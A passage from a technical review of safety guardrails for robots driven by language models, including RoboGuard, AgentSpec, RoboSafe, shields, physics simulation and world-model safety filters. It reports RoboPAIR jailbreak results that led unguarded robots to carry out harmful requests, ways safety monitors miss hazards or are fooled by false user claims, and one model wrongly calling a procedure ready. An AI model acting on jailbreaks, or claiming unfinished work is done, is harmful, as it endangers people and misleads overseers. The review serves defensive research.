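| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full access to RoboGuard's constraints and map | not applicable | 5.2% |

Since the program enforces whatever constraints it receives, the failures occurred when the language model omitted a necessary constraint. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In the office-building environments, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the attackers' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, or to 25.7% when the model's output was also more random.

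The robot completed all ten harmless tasks with and without RoboGuard. But these were tasks like inspecting a plant and counting chairs, which carry little risk of breaking the rules, so the results provide little evidence of how often RoboGuard would obstruct more delicate work.

For the physical tests, Ravichandran and colleagues used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot that built its map as it drove. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests on the unguarded robot and with none on the guarded one. The researchers attribute the improvement over the simulated tests to the simulated scenes, which they could make harder than the real ones.

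In one of these runs, the map started empty, and the user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard wrote no constraints because nobody was on the map, and the robot began to explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot from driving to them. Allowing the early moves was reasonable because exploring was harmless. But the approach relies on the person appearing on the map before the robot reaches them, which is easier to ensure with a slow robot in a corridor than with an arm working next to someone.

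### AgentSpec and RoboSafe

RoboGuard's language model writes new constraints for each scene, whereas people usually write AgentSpec's rules beforehand. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, one rule is triggered by the action "pour", checks whether the target is missing from a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as a houseplant but not a laptop, and stops the robot if so. A rule can also ask the user, run a preset action or have the agent's own language model reconsider.

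AgentSpec's designers tested it on simulated household robot tasks from a benchmark called SafeAgentBench. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With it, the agent carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the designers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. To reduce overfitting, they developed the rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest. As evidence that the rules generalize, they point out that 12 rules covered 250 cases, and that the pouring rule alone covered 96. All of these cases come from the same benchmark, so they are weaker evidence about hazards nobody had described.

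Wang, Poskitt and Sun also gave OpenAI's o1 a tenth of the hazardous cases and had it write ten rules. The rules had a precision of 95.56%, so nearly everything they stopped was hazardous, and a recall of 70.96%, so they missed about three hazardous cases in ten. (The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, but that share is the recall.) One rule missed the hazard of putting a kettle filled with wine on a burner. Another banned all pouring, including watering houseplants. They suggest stating the requirements more precisely.

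AgentSpec's pouring rule wouldn't stop the kettle commands, because none of them is called "pour". A designer would have to write another rule for rotating the wrist, with a check on what the gripper holds and who is underneath.

*RoboSafe* has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the checks while the robot works. Before each action, the model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves three similar cases from a memory of earlier decisions, and reasons about whether the action is dangerous in this situation. It then writes short tests in code, called predicates, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. If any predicate detects a risk, RoboSafe blocks the action.

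A second set of predicates deals with order. At the start of a task, the model infers three kinds of requirement from the instruction: one action must come before another (take the fork out before turning on the microwave), one must follow another within a set number of steps (turn the stove off after turning it on), or one must immediately follow another. RoboSafe checks these requirements against the record of recent actions and inserts any missing step.

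In tests with three simulated agents, RoboSafe reduced the share of hazardous tasks carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%, while success on safe tasks fell from 96.2% to 89.0%. On long tasks with requirements about order, the share of safe plans rose from 10.0% to 36.7%, but most plans were still unsafe or incomplete. In the same experiments, agents guarded by AgentSpec still carried out about 66% of the hazardous tasks, compared with none in its own designers' tests. This is most likely because hand-written rules work on the cases their writers had in mind. All three guardrails also did worse in the common test by Wang and colleagues, where RoboGuard and AgentSpec failed to intervene in about four fifths of harmful episodes and RoboSafe stopped 91% of harmless tasks.

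*RoboSafe* tested two cases on a real robot arm. The arm was to swing a knife around in one and drop a wooden block on a person lying below in the other. RoboSafe stopped both actions, but only after the arm had picked up the knife or block.

Two parts of RoboSafe's design seem questionable. *RoboSafe* attributes its resistance to jailbreaks to reasoning that doesn't depend on the attacker's prompt, but its model infers the rules about the order of actions from the user's instruction. RoboGuard's model never receives that instruction. RoboSafe also adds its own decisions to its memory whenever the code runs without errors, even if the decisions were wrong.

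*RoboSafe* calls its first set of checks "Forward Predictive Reasoning", but the predicates test the current observation and the proposed action. Any prediction happens in the language model's reasoning, and no program computes the next state. Here is how the systems so far compare:

| System | Who writes the rules | What the program tests | Does it compute a future state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLoSa* | Designer | Every state of the plan | Yes, to the end of the plan |
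| Yang and colleagues | Designer, with a model translating | The facts after the next action | Yes, one step ahead |
| RoboGuard | Language model, from general rules | The sequence of planned actions | No |
| AgentSpec | Designer, or a language model beforehand | The present state and the next action | No |
| RoboSafe | Language model, at each step | The present observation, the next action and recent actions | No |

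### Shields

Looking one step ahead may not be enough, because a robot running downhill toward a wall may already be unable to stop even though it hasn't broken any rule yet. Before the robot is switched on, shield synthesis works out which situations it must avoid and produces a shield, a program that passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example in which the rule is "always not collide" and the shield substitutes a right turn for an action that would cause a collision.

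The synthesis program treats the problem as a game between the robot, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses everything else. The robot wins if it can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that leads to a position from which the robot can't guarantee a win.

Suppose the only rule for the kettle is "no hot water on a person", and the environment may jolt the arm at any time. Once the kettle is above the person, a jolt can spill the water and the robot cannot prevent this. The shield therefore blocks the second command, although no rule forbids holding a kettle over a person. If the designer forgets to include jolts, the shield allows that command and blocks only the rotation.

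*SafeTap*, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, presents a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes spoken-style commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into a 17-bit code for gait, speed, turning and so on. Another code describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. The rules include "if the terrain is slippery, speed is at most 3" and "if the battery is low, no jumping". At each step, the shield looks up the combination of codes in a precomputed table and changes the action only when necessary.

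Each of four versions of the robot ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, human commands led to 495 rule violations and commands from a language model acting as planner led to 560, while with the shield there were none. When another language model explained the shield's corrections to the planner, unsafe proposals fell from 560 to 356, so the explanations helped but couldn't have replaced the shield. In a separate test with commands like "Show us how nervous you are", the shield again prevented every violation, though the robot's average speed fell by about a third.

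The guarantee holds whatever the language model outputs, but only if the environment behaves as the designers assumed. One assumption is that the slope changes by at most two units per step, and their simulator has the same limit. The mathematics therefore predicts zero violations in the simulator, and that result confirms that the software works, but real ground has no such limit. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the work as a first step and list sensor noise and the physics of foot contact among the problems still to solve on hardware.

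Other shields allow some risk. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user set a probability threshold along with the rule, then computes the risk of each action. The shield can remove risky actions before the agent chooses, or replace the agent's choice if it is too risky.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these proofs show that a plan obeys the rules, provided that the rules cover the harm, the map is complete and the effects are correct.

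The first condition is hardest to meet in a home, where the possible harms are too many to list. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that a designer needs only general rules, because a language model can apply them to the scene. Their results partly support this, but the hammer cases show that the model can still miss a harm by failing to write a constraint for it. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a planner with formal guarantees, makes a more modest claim. Its constraints belong to a separate layer that applies after something else has judged the task appropriate. That seems the right way to use a proof, since rules about spills or collisions will not flag cream cheese in a bowl.

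As for the map, Yang and colleagues explicitly assume perfect knowledge of which facts are true, and read those facts from the simulator in their simulated tests. Ravichandran and colleagues concede that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures, and say that preventing this requires safeguards on the robot's perception. Updating the map helps with things the robot can discover, like the person in the corridor, but not if the camera can't tell hot water from cold.

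The third condition concerns E. If the designer had listed the effect of rotating the wrist only as "the wrist is at 110 degrees", s_3 would contain no spilled water and the kettle plan would pass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* acknowledges that the method's main downside is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe, but argues that building one is worth the effort because the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. Rodríguez and Sánchez add that a shield needs a much simpler model than a full controller would, because it only corrects actions that something else has chosen. Both arguments are persuasive when a few variables, such as speed and terrain, determine what is safe.

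Pouring is harder to reduce to a few facts. A full kettle can spill at a slight tilt, while a nearly empty one may not spill until it is almost horizontal. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where a system's dynamics are critical to safety, and say RoboGuard could use a different formal language. A designer could then specify a maximum tilt, but someone would still have to calculate the angle at which the kettle begins to pour at its current fill level.

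## Running the commands in a physics simulator first

For an open cylinder, finding that angle takes one line of trigonometry. If the vessel has height h and radius r and holds water to depth f, the water reaches the rim at the tilt θ where

tan θ = (h − f) / r,

as long as the water still covers the bottom. A vessel 16 cm tall with a 7 cm radius starts to pour at 49 degrees when it is half full, and at 23 degrees when the water is 13 cm deep. A real kettle has a lid and a spout, and the water sloshes as the arm moves, so this formula is only a rough guide. A physics simulator handles such cases by calculating the motion in small time steps from shapes, masses and forces. Nobody has to write down that rotating the wrist pours water, because that follows from the kettle's shape and gravity.

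### The consequence engine

Roboticists tried this before language models controlled robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a simulator called a "consequence engine". It starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone nearby, simulates each action the robot could take next along with the other parties' movements, and scores the danger to each party. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into a hole.

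In their example, a person is walking toward a hole and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the one that is least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before they reach the hole. A guardrail that could only veto actions would have left the robot standing still while the person fell. A robot already holding a kettle over someone could use the same comparison to find the safest way to stop.

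Winfield and his coauthors tested the engine on small wheeled robots, with one or two others playing people and a virtual hole 60 cm square. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so every half second the engine could test about 30 actions, each 10 seconds into the future. On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot intercepted them every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. The two were often in equal danger, so the engine gave neither priority and the robot could miss both. It succeeded when small differences in starting time and position put one person in danger first. The team chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they considered it a matter for ethics, not engineering.

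Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to a humanoid robot that also takes spoken orders. About once a second, it simulates up to five destinations and predicts how safe each party would end up:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the party's final distance in meters from a dangerous location. Safety is 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a meter. If the person's predicted safety is above 0.75, an action's score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys any order. Otherwise the score is the person's safety alone.

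The same code produced four different behaviors. The robot avoided the dangerous location when nothing else was at stake, went there when ordered to, approached it to block a "person" who was heading for it, and delayed an order when it had to block the person first. In that last case, a predicted effect overrode a harmless-sounding command, as it should in a guardrail. But the weights need to be set carefully. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a small change in such code, even a typo, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

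### Proving what the engine will choose

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine so that a model checker, a program that explores every possible run, could examine it. Their world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the center. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

They proved that if the robot detects that a person is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person never falls into the hole. They couldn't prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two people never fell in, but the other did with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner near its goal, and from there it often couldn't reach the second person in time.

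Unlike a shield, the engine can't detect when a harmless action leads to a position where every remaining option is bad, because it simulates only one action at a time. A guardrail should therefore simulate the whole plan.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid by giving it every combination of four outcomes for four actions. They proved that it selects an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if all the other actions have the same predicted result. The proof does not show that the predictions are accurate, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system can be no better than its simulator.

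### A modern rollout, step by step

The consequence engine simulated small robots moving across a flat floor. An arm that handles objects needs a more detailed copy of its surroundings, which engineers call a digital twin. A rollout in such a twin has four steps:

1. Build the copy. The system in *CoEnv* (2026), a paper on robot arms that share a workspace, uses two or three depth cameras. Software separates the objects, matches each to a prepared 3D model, and estimates its position and orientation. It assigns physical attributes by category, so it doesn't measure them for each object.
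2. Execute the code or trajectory. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a system for automated laboratories, run the same control software as in the real lab and replace only the connections to the robots. The test therefore covers that software too.
3. Log what happens, including positions, contacts, forces, falls and spills. The log has to distinguish intended contact from accidents, since a gripper is supposed to touch what it picks up.
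4. Test the log against thresholds, such as a maximum force on a person or a maximum volume of liquid on a body. If the plan exceeds one, the guardrail blocks it and tells the planner why.

In the simulation of the kettle plan, a half-full cylinder stands in for the kettle. The grasp and the move pass. During the rotation, water starts to spill at about 49 degrees and lands on the seated person. By the end, the log shows up to 1.2 liters of liquid reaching a body, and the guardrail blocks the plan.

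Robot simulators usually calculate motion and contact but not heat, so the log is the same for boiling water and cold water. A designer can attach a temperature to the water and add a threshold for scalding, but the temperature has to come from the scene map. Without a temperature, the guardrail must either stop all pouring on people, including rinsing someone's hair, or allow some scalds.

A simulator can't predict harm that depends on something it doesn't model, and the twin may not contain any water. *CoEnv* covers only rigid objects, and Hsu and colleagues don't simulate liquids. In either twin, the kettle would be a solid object that tilts in the air without hitting anything, so the plan would probably pass.

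Some harms aren't physical, so a physics simulator can't model them. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that simulation works for safety outcomes but not for risks to a person's free will, and that it probably can't determine privacy risks within a family.

VLAs are also harder to simulate than code. A VLA chooses each action chunk from new camera images, so the simulator has to render those images realistically. *CoEnv* offers some evidence that this is difficult. A VLA trained on 200 simulated episodes and 20 human demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 10 real trials on one task and none of 10 on another. With 200 episodes of the same program recorded on the real robot instead, it succeeded in 10 of 10 and 7 of 10. The paper attributes the gap to differences in texture, lighting and camera noise. For the same reasons, a VLA might move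 differently in the simulator than in the real room, which isn't a problem for code that refers to object positions.

### What simulators have caught

Most recent systems use simulated runs to catch programs that would fail or damage equipment. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write code for an industrial arm and ran it in the manufacturer's simulator. One program reused a release height meant for boxes 10 cm tall on boxes 20 cm tall. The code was valid and the arm could reach every target, but the tip of the suction tool was 6 cm inside the box at release, so the box didn't come off. Checks on the code's structure missed this error, and a review of its meaning caught it only partly. In another task, the simulator showed that some targets were out of reach and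 that, after six successful placements, a wrist joint had turned beyond its range.

Hsu and colleagues tested six language models on a laboratory procedure. Five of them left out the step of opening the machines before inserting plates, which could have damaged the equipment. The simulator detected the collisions and returned a description of each, and every model produced a physically workable procedure within three runs. But one of these procedures left out peeling the seal off the plate before measuring it. The simulator couldn't detect this error because leaving the seal on doesn't cause a collision.

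They also checked whether a model could find such mistakes without the simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified that two plates would end up in the same place and rearranged the steps to prevent this. It then described the procedure as ready, although the robot would still have pushed plates into closed machines.

In *CoEnv*, a coding agent writes a program for several arms, runs it in the twin and revises it until it works. Before each movement on the real robots, software calculates the space every arm will sweep through and rejects the movement if any two overlap. No two arms collided in 100 real runs. The system completed 70% of its trials, compared with 50% for a version in which a model chose each step separately. *Goal-Oriented Communications for Physical AI* (2026) uses a simpler twin, which checks whether the gripper would hit an object and adds waypoints to steer around it. This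 check is purely geometric, so it would pass the kettle plan.

These results show that simulation finds physical mistakes that reading the code misses. They are weaker evidence about harm to people, because the tests involved boxes, plates and other robots. A rollout can complete its task and still be dangerous. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot-programming agents, cites a benchmark in which 38–56% of successful simulated household runs broke at least one safety rule. A guardrail therefore needs thresholds for harm separate from any test of success, and those thresholds need testing too. The survey also describes an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks, including a checker that counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin.

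According to Li and colleagues, researchers rarely measure whether a plan that passes in simulation also works on the real robot. In one study that did, 8 of 10 tasks solved in simulation also succeeded in reality. In another, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Both studies measured task success, but neither measured how often a plan that looks safe in simulation hurts someone, which matters more for a guardrail.

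### Where the copy differs from the room

Small errors in the estimated state can matter a lot. *CoEnv* lists leftover errors in object positions as a main source of its failures, and two thirds of its failed trials ended before the first milestone. The kettle's water level may matter more than its position. If the map records a depth of 8 cm and the true depth is 13 cm, the kettle starts pouring at less than half the predicted tilt.

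An object missing from the copy is worse, because no one can tell from the log that it is missing. Hsu and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring their laboratory and placing each robot in the copy by hand, but a home changes every day. Even many industrial sites still lack the digital models this approach needs, according to *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026). A cautious guardrail could treat any area outside the cameras' view as possibly occupied by a person, but it would then stop more harmless work.

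Liquids, cloth and other soft things are hard to simulate because their motion depends on properties a camera can't measure directly, such as stiffness. Practice on the real object can help. Li and colleagues describe SimEX, a system that uses a few physical trials to correct its simulator and learns tasks such as towel folding with about ten minutes of real robot time. Similar calibration should work for pouring, using cold water with nobody in the chair.

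People move, and they also react to the robot. Winfield, Blum and Liu assumed that everyone continues in a straight line at a constant speed. They limited the resulting error by starting a new simulation every half second, so the prediction improved as the robot got closer. Repeating the simulation helps while the robot can still change course, but not once water has left the kettle. Winfield and Blackmore (2021) report in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* that when two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on, they passed smoothly four times in five. The other times, both turned into each other's way and shuffled about, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past. A person who sees a kettle coming may likewise dodge in a direction that the simulation didn't include.

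A user can also give the robot false information, for example that the kettle contains cold water or that the figure in the chair is a shop dummy. If the guardrail copies this into the twin, the simulation will give the wrong answer even if its physics is perfect. The best protection is to build the twin from sensor data and keep the user's claims out of it, much as RoboGuard keeps the user's prompt away from the model that writes its constraints. But sometimes the user is the only source, as with the water's temperature if the robot has no thermal sensor. The guardrail can then simulate the plan twice, with cold water and then with boiling water. If only the boiling water causes harm, the plan is safe only if the user's claim is true, and the robot should measure the temperature or refuse.

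### Running the plan many times

The same approach works for quantities that are merely uncertain. The guardrail runs many rollouts, each with slightly different values for the water level, grip, friction and the person's position, instead of a single rollout with the best estimate of each. If k of N rollouts end in harm, the estimated risk is k/N.

Suppose a plan carries the kettle over someone at a constant tilt of 30 degrees. The best estimate of the water's depth is 10 cm, and at that depth the cylinder doesn't pour until it tilts 41 degrees, so a single rollout using that estimate shows no spill. But if the true depth is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 14 cm, water spills in about a quarter of rollouts that sample from that range.

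If none of N independent rollouts ends in harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean rollouts, the risk could still be about 1%, which is far too high for a robot that carries hot water past people every day. More rollouts lower this limit but add delay. When the dangerous direction is obvious, simulating the worst plausible case, here a depth of 14 cm, is quicker. This test is also stricter, so it will stop some plans that would have been fine.

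Varying the values helps only with uncertainties the designer thought to vary. If every rollout treats the kettle as a solid block, none will show a problem. The rollouts will also miss any danger to a person in the chair unless some of them put someone there.

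## Imagining the outcome with a learned world model

A physics simulator models only what somebody has built into it, while a learned world model is trained on recordings. Engineers record a robot's camera images and the commands sent between them over many runs, then train a network to predict the next image from the current image and a command. If the recordings include enough pouring, the network can learn that tilting a full vessel spills its contents, even though nobody has specified the vessel's shape or any law of fluid motion. Researchers often call such a prediction an "imagined" future.

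Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, distinguish models that generate future camera frames from models that predict a state. The state is usually latent, meaning a compressed list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the image:

z_t = Enc(o_t),  ẑ_{t+1} ~ f(z_t, a_t),

where o_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the command, and f is the learned model of how the world changes. The program feeds each predicted state back into f with the next command, so a chunk of 16 commands yields 16 predicted states. A decoder network can turn a latent state back into a picture, but a check can skip that step and judge the latent state itself, which saves time.

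This approach suits motor commands that can't be checked with rules about named actions. A VLA's action chunk is a table of joint angles or gripper positions, so a rule about pouring can't be applied to it when no entry is labeled "pour". A world model can work directly with these numbers because it is trained on similar ones, paired with the images that followed. It also avoids some of the work of building a digital twin, and Mei and colleagues point out that video models can learn from footage how soft objects move.

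A drawback of a learned world model is that nobody can inspect the physics it has learned. Mei and colleagues report that video models sometimes make objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways. The most dangerous errors for a guardrail are those that make an unsafe command look safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose internal state no longer includes an obstacle that is out of view, so the predicted path looks clear. The paper adds that a latent state may omit details that matter for safety, especially if the model was rewarded in training only for predicting progress on a task. A model trained on tea-making might represent the position of the cup but not the person beside it.

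### Choosing among several futures

Robot policies that learn from human demonstrations often have more than one way to do a task. A robot picking up a cup may grip the handle or put a finger inside the rim. Both are fine with an empty cup, but a guest who is about to drink from it would prefer the handle. FOREWARN, the system in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), chooses between such plans by predicting and comparing their outcomes:

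1. The policy generates 100 action plans for the present scene, and a program groups them into six representative ones.
2. A world model encodes the camera images and predicts 64 future latent states for each plan, of which the program keeps 16.
3. A small adapter converts these states into a form that a vision-language model, a version of Llama 3.2, can take in place of images. The model describes each outcome in a sentence, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
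4. The same model reads the six descriptions along with the task and picks the most suitable plan.

In symbols, the chosen plan is

a* = argmax over a in {a¹, …, a⁶} of 𝔼_{z ~ f(z_t, a)} [ R(N(z; ℓ); ℓ) ],

where z is the sequence of predicted states, N turns it into a narration, and R measures how well the narration fits the task description ℓ. The expectation 𝔼 averages over possible futures. In practice, FOREWARN uses only the most likely future for each plan, and R never appears as a number because the model simply names its choice.

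Wu and colleagues trained the world model on 300 real runs per task, including failures, and hand-wrote the narrations used to train the language model. In tests with a cup and a bag of chips, 82% of FOREWARN's narrations were correct. When the same language model learned to narrate from the current image and the raw commands, without a world model, only 37% were correct. GPT-4o's narrations were correct 35% of the time with pictures decoded from the world model's predictions and 52% of the time with pictures of what really happened. So the language model needed both the world model's predictions and training to notice small differences in how the gripper touches an object.

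The table shows how often the robot completed each task as the description required, over 20 trials. The last column gives results for a simpler system, a classifier that labels each predicted outcome a success or failure without describing it.

| Task | Policy alone | FOREWARN | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, original description | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Chip bag, original description | 20% | 70% | 70% |
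| Fork into bowl, original description | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Cup, new description | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Chip bag, new description | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Fork into bowl, new description | 30% | 60% | 20% |

The new description of the cup task mentioned oil on the handle, which made the rim the safer place to grip. The classifier had learned a fixed criterion for success and failed every trial. FOREWARN adapted because a language model interprets "by the handle" differently when the task description mentions oil. This is a strong argument for separating prediction from judgment, because the prediction stays the same when the standard for success changes.

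FOREWARN isn't yet a guardrail. It always picks one of the six plans, even if all of them pour hot water on someone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the policy already offers a suitable plan. It also judges plans by R, which measures how well an outcome fits what the user asked for, so given a malicious request, it would tend to choose the plan that carries it out best. A guardrail would need to replace ℓ with a description of harm that the user can't edit.

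Wu and colleagues tested a version that accepts or rejects a single plan. In a small test with new task descriptions and 20 plans per task, it rejected 78% of bad plans but also 27% of good ones. Most of the system's errors came from the world model, whose predictions were right in 78% of cases. Choosing among six plans takes 3.7 seconds, almost all of it spent processing language.

### Judging the compressed state directly

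A classifier adapts badly to new tasks, but it is fast, and some outcomes are unwelcome in any task. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use one in a latent safety filter. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns a score m(z) that is negative for failures. The filter then learns a second score:

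V(z) = min { m(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. If V is negative, the robot has failed already or will fail whatever it does next. This is the same idea as a shield's game against the environment, with learned physics instead of hand-written rules. When the next action would bring V too low, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps V highest. In a simulated task with two blocks that the arm mustn't knock over, the filter recognized at step 14 that they were bound to fall. The classifier on its own detected the failure at step 28, when they were lying down.

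The team then trained a filter for lifting an open bag of Skittles, using 1,300 recorded runs that included 150 demonstrations of spills. A badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs only one Skittle fell out. The filter worked on Skittles bags of other colors but failed on two kinds of M&M's bag, probably because these are stiffer and move differently. Nakamura and colleagues stress that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some unsafe runs. To train a filter that prevents scalds, engineers would have to stage those runs with a dummy.

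The model also can't predict what its sensors don't detect. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that should lift a pan before it overheats. With an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed to prevent burning in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, the robot lifted the pan every time. A kettle poses the same problem, because an ordinary camera doesn't detect its temperature. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike.

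One partial remedy is to track the model's recent errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes a moment later from the real image. The filter then uses the lowest V among all states within a certain distance of its next prediction, and that distance grows with the recent errors. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. This filter steered the car away in time, while earlier filters let it crash. The filter is strictest at first, loosens while its predictions are accurate, and tightens again after errors. This works for a skidding car but less well for a kettle that pours only once, because accurate predictions while the robot carries the kettle may have loosened the filter before the pour.

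*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) applies latent prediction only to the closing of the gripper. Half a second before the gripper closes, ContactGuard takes the action chunk that the policy has already chosen and predicts the latent state half a second after closing. A simple classifier, trained on about 250 labeled attempts per task, estimates the probability that the grasp will fail, and the robot aborts if that probability is too high. In 50 live runs for each of four grasps, ContactGuard caught at least 76% of failures, with the lowest rate for a towel and the highest, 100%, for a box. It would have aborted between 4% and 25% of good grasps.

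To test whether the system reacts to the action or only to a risky-looking scene, the researchers kept the image from a successful grasp and substituted the commands from a failed one. The predicted probability of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task, so the action affects the prediction, though not reliably for every object. ContactGuard cannot recover after an abort, and the failures it predicts are fumbled grasps, which are rarely dangerous. It would check how the robot picks up the kettle but not how it pours, because the gripper stays closed during pouring.

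### WAtcher and its Safe-Guard head

ContactGuard needs a world model separate from the policy, but some newer policies already contain one. These policies, called world-action models, predict future images and actions with one network, and they normally execute whatever actions they generate. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy's own predictions to check each action chunk before the robot moves.

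WAtcher's policy has 1 billion parameters, most of them in a "video expert" derived from a much larger video generator. A smaller "action expert" proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which lasts about a second. The video expert then runs again to predict the result of that chunk by denoising, gradually turning random noise into images. For this check, the program holds the 16 commands fixed and denoises only the future images, in two steps and at low resolution. During training, the images and actions received different amounts of noise, so the network learned to predict images from actions that were already free of noise.

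Candidate-conditioned imagination predicts the outcome of the action chunk being checked. This conditioning matters because a world-action model normally predicts what follows from the actions it generates itself, and that prediction wouldn't show what happens if a different chunk makes the gripper open too soon.

A small separate network called Safe-Guard, with 1.7 million parameters, judges the result. It receives the current camera views, the last predicted frame for each camera, the robot's joint readings and all 16 commands. It outputs a risk r_{t,k} between 0 and 1 for each command k, and another, r_t^cls, for the chunk as a whole. The chunk's risk is the highest of these:

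ρ_t = max( max_k r_{t,k}, r_t^cls ).

Taking the maximum keeps a brief danger from disappearing in an average. If 15 commands have a risk of 0.02 and one has a risk of 0.9, the average is below 0.08, but the chunk's risk is 0.9. The whole-chunk score covers hazards that can't be attributed to any one command, such as an object gradually slipping out of the gripper. Removing it lowered the share of hazards that Safe-Guard detected in one test from 94.3% to 91.7%.

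If ρ_t reaches a set threshold, the robot discards the chunk and retreats. In simulation, it keeps its grip and moves back toward where the last accepted chunk began. The retreat uses at most 16 commands, each turning a joint by at most 0.02 radians, so no joint moves more than about 18 degrees. The policy then receives a new image and proposes another chunk. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

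Retreating is better than freezing, particularly for an arm that is holding something. But the last accepted chunk started only about a second earlier. If the robot has been holding the kettle over someone for longer than that, it will retreat to another position above the same person, and may stop there.

### Making hazards to learn from

Demonstrations rarely include accidents, so Shan and colleagues built a program that causes them. It takes a moment from a successful demonstration and alters the next chunk. Some changes are general, such as shifting the motion, speeding it up or delaying one arm. Others are meant to cause a specific accident, for example by lowering the hand into the table or opening the gripper slightly so that the object slips.

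The program runs each altered chunk in one of two simulators and labels it according to what happens. A chunk is risky if it leads to one of four types of hazard:

- unintended contact, such as hitting the table or another object
- loss of support, such as dropping something or failing to hang it up
- a general motion error that causes one of those events or exceeds a motion limit
- a semantic danger, for example when a knife touches someone's hand or a sharp object ends up less than 5 cm from a model animal

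Failing at the task doesn't count as a hazard by itself. GPT-6 Astra reviewed ambiguous cases, and people verified the labels of additional examples from a real robot arm. The full set has 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them risky. Two people checked 300 examples chosen at random and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

Labeling by physical events is a sound choice because the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, but it limits what Safe-Guard can learn. The list doesn't include spilled liquid or burns, so there is little reason to expect Safe-Guard to flag the robot emptying the kettle over somebody.

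### How well Safe-Guard detects and prevents hazards

Shan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe chunks accepted. Guessing scores 50%. On a blind set of 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard scored 92.1%. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that they trained on the same data scored 89.4%, and a monitor modeled on ContactGuard scored 87.9%. On four tasks absent from the training data, Safe-Guard's score dropped steeply to 75.9%, and the other two scored 73.7% and 70.8%. This drop matters because a household robot will constantly meet unfamiliar tasks.

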